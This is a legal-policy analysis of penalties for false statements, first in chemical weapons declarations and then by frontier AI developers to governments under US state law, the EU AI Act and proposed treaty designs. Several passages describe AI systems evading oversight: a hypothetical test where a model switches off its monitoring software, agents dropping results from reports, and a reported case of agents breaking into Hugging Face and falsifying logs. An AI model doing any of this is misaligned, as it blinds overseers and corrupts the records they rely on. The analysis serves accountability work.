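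States have tried other solutions. The International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons, a group of governments that France launched in 2018, shares information about people suspected of chemical attacks, and Syria has now joined it. The group's work concerns the use of weapons and does not cover false tonnage declarations by companies. Syria is also trying suspects in their absence, but Russia doesn't have to enforce a verdict. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a more practical remedy by requiring states to be able to prosecute their nationals for banned acts committed abroad, since the suspect is often in their home country.

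### What *Bond* left open

Constitutions may also limit national laws that carry out a treaty. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. She took an arsenic compound from her employer, ordered another chemical online, and spread the chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend got a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the U.S. Code section *Prohibited activities*, which makes it a crime to knowingly possess or use a chemical weapon and allows a prison sentence of any length. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

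The law's literal wording covered Bond, since it defines a chemical weapon broadly enough to include almost any toxic chemical used to cause harm. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices in *Bond v. United States* (2014), held that the law still did not apply to her. American states normally punish local assaults, and the court would not assume that Congress meant to take over that job unless it said so clearly. Because the ruling was about what the statute meant, the court did not decide whether Congress could have punished Bond under a more clearly worded law.

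The question of whether a treaty can expand Congress's lawmaking powers goes back to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds because it implemented a treaty with Britain. The Court suggested that a valid treaty lets Congress pass laws it might otherwise have no power to pass. Bond asked the justices to overrule or limit that decision, but the majority declined to consider the request. Justice Scalia would have held that a treaty cannot expand Congress's lawmaking powers. Justice Thomas thought treaties could deal only with matters of international concern, and Justice Alito thought the Chemical Weapons Convention went too far if it required the government to punish ordinary local crimes. How far the Constitution lets Congress go in implementing treaties is therefore still unsettled.

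The uncertainty matters less for false declarations, because Congress has the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce. Requiring a company to report on chemicals it makes or trades is well within that power, with or without a treaty. Lying to a federal department is also clearly a federal concern. Both points would also apply to a company that trains AI models for sale.

*Bond* could matter if a prosecutor tried to use the weapons offence itself, which covers anyone who knowingly assists a violation "in any way" and applies to American nationals abroad. The ruling shouldn't help a manager who falsified a declaration to hide a nerve agent plant, since that is the kind of conduct the convention mainly exists to prevent. But a manager who falsified one to hide 3 tonnes of an industrial chemical from a competitor would have a good argument that the weapons law wasn't meant to cover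 him.

Other federations' courts have given opposite answers to the question that the American court avoided. Britain's Privy Council, then the highest court for Canada, held in 1937 that signing a treaty does not let the Canadian parliament legislate on subjects that belong to the provinces. Australia's High Court decided in the *Tasmanian Dam* case of 1983 that the federal parliament may carry out a treaty even on a subject it would otherwise have to leave to the states.

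## What penalties do AI developers face today for false statements to governments?

As of December 2026, a frontier developer that lies about the dangers of its models can be fined under the AI laws of California and the European Union. Laws in New York and Illinois will also allow fines from 1 January 2027. None of these laws makes the lie a crime, so a prison sentence would be possible only under older laws on deceiving officials, which protect some governments much better than others.

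Suppose a developer tests a new model ten times to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and one test finds something alarming. The safety manager leaves out that test, and the company's summary states that testing found no serious risk.

### California's ban

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

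The Act's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids a large developer from making such a statement about its compliance with its safety framework. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

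The ban doesn't specify who must receive the statement, so the summary with the missing test would violate it whether the company posted it on its website or sent it to an official. But the ban covers only certain subjects. If a developer understated its computing power to stay outside the Act, that might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, although a large developer would still be liable for failing to publish the required documents.

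The state doesn't have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false. The Act exempts a false statement only if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If the safety manager honestly thought the tenth test was faulty but never checked, the company could still be liable. British prosecutors could not convict a chemical manager of making a false statement for the same carelessness.

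The penalty is civil and can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, and only large developers are liable, so a smaller frontier developer is subject to the ban but faces no penalty under the Act for breaking it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The Act imposes no penalty on the manager who removed the test.

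California's legislature considered tougher rules. Amendments to SB 53 added the good-faith exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The April 2024 version of an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required developers of certain models to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury, with the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Amendments removed the perjury clause that August, and the governor vetoed the bill in September.

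### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended version's ban on false statements matches California's almost word for word, including the exception (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

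According to the National Law Review, the first version of New York's RAISE Act banned false statements only in the documents that developers produced to comply with it. That ban also covered omissions, but it applied only if the developer acted "knowingly". The amendment dropped the knowledge requirement, which makes a case easier to prove, and extended the ban beyond those documents. But the ban no longer mentions omissions, so if a developer left a test out of a summary, the state would have to show that the omission made the rest of the summary misleading. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

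A second New York rule does specify who must receive the information. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement names the company, its main owners, its addresses and its contacts. If it contains false information, the office can, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the developer fails to correct it. The office doesn't need to sue, or to prove that the developer knew the information was false or that the error was material.

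Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same kind of ban on materially false or misleading statements, with a good-faith exception and the same penalties as New York's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law.

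Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the state laws as covering any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can use. On that reading, the laws reach much further than the British chemical offence, which doesn't expressly cover statements made abroad, although collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be harder.

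### The auditors

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes a law under which a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing these organizations must cover "material misrepresentations" in their applications, audit reports and disclosures. The law contains no fine and no rule about developers who lie to the organizations. If someone later sues a developer over harm, an audit done to the identified standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

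The second law is stricter. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out AI audits needed to comply with California law. The auditor must sign a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements, describe any material gaps in the access or evidence it had, and keep its supporting documents for at least ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. Hugo Pena, the ship surveyor who certified a separator he had not tested, was criminally convicted for a lie similar to a false audit statement, but under a general federal law.

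A developer that hides the tenth test from its auditor could still break the main bans in California, New York and Illinois if what it tells the auditor is a statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework. The ten years of audit files would help the state prove what the developer told the auditor. An auditor who honestly relied on the developer's lie would also be a witness for the Attorney General, and most cases of false chemical declarations have no such witness.

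### Fines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, has two rules on false information. The first, Article 99(5), covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a company gives in reply to a request from a national authority or a notified body, an organisation that certifies products. The maximum fine is €7.5 million or 1 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. National authorities enforce this rule, and in some countries a court imposes the fine. Article 99 requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", the standard that the Court of Justice applied to Greece over the Yugoslav maize.

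Article 101 matters more to frontier developers. It lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model that "intentionally or negligently" supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. The developer can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine.

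If the Commission asked for the results of all ten tests and received nine, the answer would be "incomplete" whether or not the summary as a whole was misleading, and the company would be liable if it had been negligent. If the company had sent the summary without being asked, the Commission would have to rely on a breach of one of the Act's other duties, for which Article 101 sets the same maximum fine.

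As under Euratom, the Commission punishes the company directly and cannot penalise the person who wrote the false figure. But it can fine a developer in proportion to its size, a power it does not have over nuclear operators under Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty.

| Law | State of mind | Addressee | Maximum penalty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None, but good-faith and reasonable statements are exempt | Anyone | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Civil, Attorney General |
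| New York, RAISE Act, safety statements (from 2027) | Same as California | Anyone | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Civil, Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act, disclosure statement (from 2027) | None | State AI office | $1,000 a day until corrected | Administrative, state AI office |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Good-faith exception | No particular recipient in law firms' summaries | $1 million, then $3 million | Civil, Attorney General |
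| EU AI Act, Article 99(5) | None stated, but intent or negligence affects the fine | National authority or notified body, in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover | Administrative in most countries, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentional or negligent | European Commission, in reply to a request | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | Administrative, European Commission |

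### What American criminal law adds

The state AI laws leave other laws in force. The duties in New York's Act add to those under other laws, and SB 53 has a similar clause. A civil penalty therefore does not prevent a prosecution if a general criminal offence applies.

New York's penal law makes it a misdemeanour to give a public office a written document knowing that it contains a false statement and that the office will keep it on file. If the person also intends to defraud the state, the offence is a felony with a maximum of four years in prison. A developer's employee who knowingly sends the state's AI office a false incident report would probably commit at least the misdemeanour. California punishes knowingly filing a "false or forged instrument" in a public office with up to three years, but its courts have had trouble deciding which documents count as instruments, and a safety summary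 may not.

A false statement to a federal agency comes under section 1001 if it is knowing, willful and material and concerns a matter within the agency's jurisdiction. The agency most likely to receive one from an AI developer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Section 1001 applies even if the developer had no duty to speak. In *Rodgers*, the Supreme Court case on the meaning of "jurisdiction", for example, the defendant had phoned the FBI to report a kidnapping that never happened.

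Materiality is harder to prove, because the center cannot approve or block a model. The defence would argue that there was no decision for the lie to influence. Prosecutors would reply that the lie could have affected which tests the center ran or what it told other agencies about the model, and courts require only that a statement was capable of having an influence. The prosecutors' argument looks stronger, but they would prefer a case in which the agency had to make a decision.

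The missing test causes a more serious problem. Section 1001 covers the false statement "Testing found no serious risk." But if the developer had sent the nine results without comment, each result would be true, and prosecutors would have to charge concealment. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned an official's convictions for concealing facts from ethics advisers and investigators because no law had clearly required him to disclose them. A developer in a voluntary testing programme could make the same argument. Section 1001 therefore covers lies told in a voluntary programme, but it covers silence poorly unless another rule creates a duty to disclose.

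Prosecutors have punished a company for misleading federal evaluators before. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the aviation officials who were assessing what training airline crews needed for the 737 MAX. The pilots had hidden a change to the plane's flight-control software, so the officials' report left the software out. Boeing's criminal penalty was $243.6 million, for conspiracy to defraud the United States, a charge that covers obstructing a government agency by deceit. The following year a jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors had put on trial. The case shows that the penalty for deceiving technical evaluators can be far larger than $1 million, and that convicting an individual can be hard.

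US fraud laws do not cover every false statement to a government. Federal mail and wire fraud require a scheme to obtain money or property. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an unissued state licence is not property in the government's hands, so lying to a regulator to get one was not mail fraud. A developer that used the same false safety claims to win customers or investors could still be guilty of defrauding them.

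### A voluntary accord and possible federal laws

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks it, or never appoints the auditor, commits no offence.

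A lie about keeping the accord could be punishable under other laws. If a signatory told a federal official that its auditor had found no problems when it had found several, section 1001 might apply, although the defence could argue that an accord with no legal force gives the official no authority over the matter. The Federal Trade Commission could treat the same claim in the company's advertising as a deceptive practice. That would be a civil case, and a first violation usually leads to an order to stop rather than a fine.

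Federal law came closer to creating a duty to declare in 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical declarations, proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies that trained very large models. Because the reports would have gone to a federal department, a knowingly false one would have come under section 1001, as a false tonnage in a chemical declaration does. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule.

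The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would bring back compulsory reporting in a stronger form. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over information on request, or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Section 1001 would apply to what they told the department. The duty to hand over information would also help prosecutors in a case like the nine results, where the developer says nothing false.

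SB 53 could have a similar effect without an Act of Congress. It lets California's emergency office accept incident reporting under a federal rule or guidance document in place of its own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose the federal route would normally report to a federal agency, so the maximum penalty for a knowingly false report would rise from a civil penalty to five years in prison for the person responsible.

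### Britain and China

The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. No British statute requires developers to report to it, and English law has no general offence, like section 1001, of lying to an official. The Fraud Act 2006 punishes a dishonest false representation with up to ten years in prison, but only if the person intends to gain money or property or to cause someone a loss. Hiding the tenth test could therefore be fraud if the developer did it to win a government contract, but probably not if it did so to avoid embarrassment.

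If Parliament required AI developers to report, the Perjury Act 1911 would fill much of this gap. Section 5 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a report or other document that an Act of Parliament authorises or requires. It doesn't cover a developer's voluntary report to the institute, but it would cover a report required by a future AI statute, even if that statute didn't include its own offence for false statements.

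Some AI companies already face criminal liability in Britain for false statements under the Online Safety Act 2023, a law written mainly for social media and search engines. The Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information from the services it regulates. A person who knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom materially false information in reply can go to prison for up to two years. A chatbot that searches the web may be a regulated service. But Ofcom's questions concern illegal and harmful content, so the offence would cover a false answer about biological weapons tests only if Ofcom had a reason to ask about them.

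China requires online services that can shape public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, and its 2023 rules on generative AI extend this duty to generative AI services that can do the same. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a provider that obtains its filing by concealing facts or submitting false materials loses the filing and receives a warning. In serious cases the regulator can suspend updates to the service and fine the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). The fine is trivial for a large developer, but losing the filing could keep its product off the market. The rule is administrative and covers information the regulator needs to control online content, not catastrophic risk.

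### When the penalties will be tested

New York and Illinois cannot penalise a false statement made before their laws take effect in January 2027. California's Attorney General could have acted at any time in 2026, but would first have had to find a false statement. Large developers send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, usually every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so journalists and rival companies can't check them. California's law, SB 53, gives the office no power to inspect a developer or run its own tests.

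The state is therefore likely to depend on insiders, as the Coast Guard does. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. A researcher who ran the tenth test would probably qualify. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. The Act offers no reward like the one a ship's engineer can receive. But more people are likely to know about a lie at an AI developer than at a chemical plant, because several people usually run and review a model's safety tests.

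Starting in 2027, the emergency office will publish a yearly report on incidents, and the Attorney General will publish one on employees' reports. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

### The duties to declare that already exist

Frontier developers must already report several things to governments that an international body would want to know. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and all three laws require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Wilson Sonsini notes that all three also require regular summaries on internal use. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. In New York and California, they must keep for five years the unredacted version of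 anything they publish.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan runs of this size months ahead, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. Providers of these models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

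No American state requires a similar notice, but New York could require something close to it without passing another law. The disclosure statement that developers file there must contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act also lets the office consider further reporting requirements. If the office used the same form to ask about planned training runs, a false answer would bring the daily penalty, even without proof that the developer knew it was false. An employee who knew the answer was false could also be prosecuted under the state's general law on false filings. A court might object that the legislature meant the form to collect only names and addresses.

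## How could an international AI body make sure that developers' misstatements are crimes at home?

No international body yet receives declarations from frontier developers, so only plans can be compared. Researchers have published several since 2023, and these mainly cover states' obligations and the consequences for states that cheat. The most detailed plan would require states to punish private people for forbidden research, but its penalty clause does not cover lying about a training run.

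### Penalties in the published plans

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies or AI projects. To be certified, a state would need rules that meet an international minimum, and its own regulators would oversee developers. To press other states to join, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those states.

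The report's executive summary does not include a criminal offence for developers that lie to their regulators, but the plan's international minimum could include one. The report also describes a stronger version of the plan, in which the organisation certifies a state only after the state has written the trade restrictions into its own law. Enforcement, which normally requires states to act together, would then happen unless they acted together to prevent it.

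The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, has drafted treaty articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Before a run that needs approval, the state would have to send a new technical body all the training code and data, with an estimate of the total operations. States would also have to register their large clusters of AI chips and update the register at least every 90 days. To meet both duties for privately owned clusters, governments would depend on what companies told them.

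Under the penal clause in Article IX of the draft, each state must have an agency that imposes penalties "to deter domestic researchers and organizations from conducting restricted research", and must enact or amend its laws so that the agency can do so. Restricted research means work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine the treaty's verification. Understating a run's operations to get it approved is not research, so the clause doesn't cover it. The clause also doesn't require criminal penalties, although the draft's notes mention the fines and imprisonment in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent.

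Article X protects whistleblowers who report "falsification of declarations". The treaty would therefore protect an engineer who exposed a false figure, but Article IX would leave the state free not to punish the person who invented it. The gap may be an oversight. The same clause, with "shall" added, is in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, on the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its drafters are not well-versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

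Other authors treat enforcement as a matter between governments. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that violations might lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, and that otherwise the main harm to a state would be to its reputation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for every state that fear of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement. Even if fear does keep governments compliant, a company can still deceive a government that intends to comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an international agency with domestic regulation, which is where any offence would have to be created, and recommends starting with small steps.

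### Where official talks stand

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not set up a system of company declarations like the OPCW's.

The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, have agreed on much less. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reports in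 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China AI dialogue as established. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report on his speech, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The direct channel would let each side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. The report does not quote him mentioning a body that receives companies' declarations or promising to change criminal law.

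Even a warning channel would depend on companies telling the truth. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. If a company gave the US government a false account of an incident and an official passed it on to China, the Chinese government might conclude that the US government had lied. Both governments therefore have a reason to make false reports punishable even without a treaty. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that the relationship would allow.

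### An application with two false answers

Suppose that states nevertheless create an AI body that approves training runs. It reviews every run above 10^25 operations and requires outside safety tests above 10^26. A developer files a plan before training and a final report afterwards, and both give the run as 8×10^25 operations. The run actually used 3×10^26, so the false figure let the developer avoid the outside tests. The final report lists nine safety tests, all passed. It leaves out a tenth, in which the model switched off the software monitoring it.

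The compute figure is easier to prove false. Scher and colleagues rate Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second in the number format their draft uses as a standard. At half that speed, 100,000 of these chips would take about 19 days to perform 8×10^25 operations and about 70 days to perform 3×10^26. The extra 51 days would show up in the electricity bills and the cluster's job records, and the engineers on shift would remember them.

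Who can collect that evidence depends on where the chips are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts a national regulator, which has legal authority at home but little reach abroad, with a treaty body that could inspect sites across its member states. A prosecutor could seize the job records of a cluster at home but would need help from the body or a foreign government to obtain the records of a cluster abroad.

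The treaty also has to define what developers count. The institute's draft treats pre-training (the first long computation on a large dataset) and post-training (the later adjustment of the model) as each being a training run. Under similar wording, a developer could claim that it had spent 8×10^25 operations on one run and 2.2×10^26 on another, and had truthfully reported the first. It would still have failed to declare the larger run, but many countries punish a missing declaration more lightly than a false one. A rule that adds up all the computation behind a finished model would rule out this defence.

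A false statement in the plan filed before training is harder to prosecute than one in the final report. The plan contains an estimate, and an honest developer may decide halfway through to train for longer. Prosecutors would have to prove that the developer already intended to exceed the estimate when it filed the plan. A duty to tell the body as soon as the plan changes would solve this, because the developer would then have to file a correction or break the law.

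The list of tests is also a matter of fact if the form asks for every test the developer ran. If it asks only for "relevant results", the developer can say it thought an omitted test was irrelevant. Whether a test "failed" is a matter of fact only if someone set the pass mark beforehand.

A statement such as "the risk is acceptable" is a judgement, which a court can rarely find false. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a civil case about a company's statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that the audience would expect to hear. If a safety manager wrote that the risk was acceptable while telling colleagues the opposite, she would be misstating her own belief, and her emails could prove it.

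| Statement in the final report | Can a court find it false? | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "The run used 8×10^25 operations" | Yes, if the treaty defines what to count | Job records, electricity use, chip rental bills |
| "We ran these nine tests" | Yes, if the form asks for all tests | Test logs, staff who ran the tests |
| "The model passed" | Only against a pass mark set in advance | The test protocol and the raw results |
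| "The risk is acceptable" | Rarely, unless the author didn't believe it or hid its basis | Emails, minutes, the author's own notes |

The body can therefore make judgements easier to check by asking for the facts behind them. The form could ask who made the risk assessment, which test results that person had seen, and whether anyone on the safety team had objected in writing. A false answer to any of these questions could support a prosecution.

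### Who knew, if AI agents wrote the report?

An offence that requires knowledge, such as the British one for chemical declarations, is committed only if a person knew about the misstatement. A manager who tells an AI agent to leave out the monitoring test is as guilty as if he had typed the report himself. But if the agent compiled the report from thousands of log files and dropped the test on its own, and the manager signed without checking, nobody is guilty of the offence.

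An agent might also change the records that the report relies on. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. If agents falsified a cluster's job records, the developer's staff could unknowingly report a false number.

An offence that covers recklessness would apply to a manager who knew that the agent made such mistakes and signed anyway, but not to one who had no warning. Rules that attribute an employee's knowledge to the company don't help either, because the law does not treat software as an employee, so the company's knowledge has to come from a person.

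One remedy is to require a named officer to sign the report and certify that a person checked certain figures against the original records. If nobody made that check, the certificate itself is false, and the officer knows it. American law uses this method for company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 allows up to ten years in prison for an executive who certifies a financial report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements.

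Another option is to make it an offence for a company to file a false report without reasonable procedures for checking it. Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud has a similar defence for companies with reasonable procedures, but it applies only if a person has committed fraud. An AI version would have to drop that condition. Developers could reasonably object to a criminal conviction for an undetected software error, so a large fine might suit this offence better than prison for managers.

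Either remedy needs records of what the agents did. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries' AI rules, and one of its criteria is whether agents' behaviour can be traced. *Treaty-Following AI* explores agents that developers would build to follow a treaty's text. Such an agent might refuse to report 8×10^25 when the logs showed 3×10^26, but someone could still edit its draft.

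### A treaty duty to enact a defined offence

The most direct design is a treaty article that defines the crime. It could require each state to punish anyone who, knowingly or recklessly, gives the body or a national authority materially false or misleading information, or leaves out information that the treaty requires. It could also require a maximum sentence of at least a certain length, cover companies, and apply to each state's nationals abroad. The EU's directive on fraud against its budget works similarly.

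Both false answers in the invented case would fall within the offence. The compute figure is material because it put the run below the 10^26 threshold, and the offence's wording on omissions covers the missing test. If the manager who signed the report had moved to another member state, that state would have the same offence, so the dual criminality requirement would not block his extradition. The treaty could oblige that state to extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors.

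This design's main weakness is that every member would have to pass its own law. If the state where the developer works had not done so, the lie would not be a crime there. The Chemical Weapons Convention's record suggests that many members would delay. The AI treaty could therefore admit only states that had already passed the law, but it would then start more slowly.

An offence defined in national law could outlast the treaty that required it. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw from an agreement on four months' notice, because technology and the positions of rival states change quickly. Withdrawal would end the state's duty to have the offence but would not repeal the statute. A developer could still face trial for a false report it had already filed, unless the legislature had made the law depend on membership.

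### Declarations filed through a national authority

Under the OPCW's arrangement, a developer would report to an office of its own government, which would report to the AI body. The state would need one law that obliges developers to report and another that punishes false reports, and many states already have the latter.

In the United States, section 1001 would cover both false answers if the form asked for every test. In Britain, the Perjury Act would cover them if a statute required the report, unless the manager was only reckless.

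This design deals best with the problem of evidence, because the official who received the report could testify, and the police could get a warrant for the job records without asking the AI body to waive its inspectors' immunity. It would also expose a state that had no such law, since that state's declarations would be missing or plainly incomplete. The body could do little about this except complain to the state or, if the treaty allowed it, refuse to approve runs there.

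The greatest danger is that a government would not want to expose a false figure that it had sent to the body. Under the institute's draft, the technical body would share every declaration with the United States and China, and each would check it independently. A second government with its own satellite pictures and power estimates could notice that a run had lasted 70 days instead of 19, even if the first government did not want to investigate.

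Reporting duties must also apply both where the company is based and where the chips are. If a developer had its headquarters in one state and rented a cluster in another, each authority might assume that the other was handling the report. A treaty could make the company's home state responsible for the full declaration and require the state with the chips to report their use separately. Both governments could then compare the two figures for the same run.

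### An assimilation clause for statements made to the body

If developers reported directly to the AI body, an assimilation clause like the International Criminal Court's could require each state to punish lies told to the body as it punishes lies told to its own regulators. States would not have to agree on a definition of the offence or on a penalty.

The effect of a clause requiring equal treatment would vary by country. The United States could extend section 1001 to statements made to the body. England has no equivalent, but Parliament could bring reports to the body under the Perjury Act by treating them as reports required by an Act of Parliament. A country that punishes false filings only with administrative fines would extend those fines, which would not support extradition. The clause would therefore have to require a criminal penalty as well as equal treatment.

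Every state would still have to amend its law, and until a state did so, a developer there could probably lie to the body without committing a crime.

Because the AI body would hold the application and the original figures, it would know about the false statement without the government telling it, and it could ask the state to prosecute. The OPCW doesn't have this role. The treaty could then require the state to submit the case to its prosecutors and report their decision. In return, the body would have to agree in advance to release the application to the court and let the official who received it testify.

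### Approval only for developers from certified states

The last design uses developers' interests to get laws passed. The AI body would accept an application only from a developer whose home state had passed a review of its laws, including its law on false declarations. States could add the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues proposed, but then every participating state would have to pass an import ban. Without those restrictions, only the states where developers want to train would have to legislate.

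In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack describe a regime in which a state could lose certification if its rules are too lax or it fails to enforce them. The bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering are precedents. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that such bodies monitor whether states adopt good rules and sometimes check whether states enforce them.

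A reviewer could quickly find out whether a country has a false-declaration law, but would have much more trouble judging whether anyone uses it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses public searches to assess countries' ability to enforce AI rules across borders, looking for such things as cooperation agreements with other regulators. In its separate grades for rules on AI agents, however, a country needs regulatory action as well as rules to reach either of the top two. A review of false-declaration laws would also need to look for action. Counting convictions would be a poor test, because there could be none either when developers are honest or when prosecutors are inactive. It would be better to ask whether officials compare declared operations with electricity use, and what they did about the last discrepancy they found.

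In the invented case, a developer from an uncertified state could not have filed the application. A developer from a certified state would face trial under its home law, and reviewers would already have checked that this law covered omissions, recklessness and acts abroad. If prosecutors there ignored the case, the body could suspend the state's certification. But that would also block the state's honest developers, and the body would hesitate to suspend the United States or China because a treaty without either would control very little.

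Under any of the four designs, the body could also cancel the developer's approval, but by then the run would be over and the developer would have the model.

| Design | Who must legislate | If a state does not | Barrier it handles best | Barrier it handles worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined offence | Every member | Breach of the treaty, but no crime there | Suspects abroad, since the offence is the same everywhere | A government that doesn't want to prosecute |
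| National authority | States with developers or large clusters | Missing or unreliable declarations | Evidence, since the state holds it | A government that has passed on the lie itself |
| Assimilation clause | Every member, by extending an existing law | Lies to the body go unpunished there | A government that claims not to know, since the body can refer cases | Suspects abroad, since offences and sentences differ |
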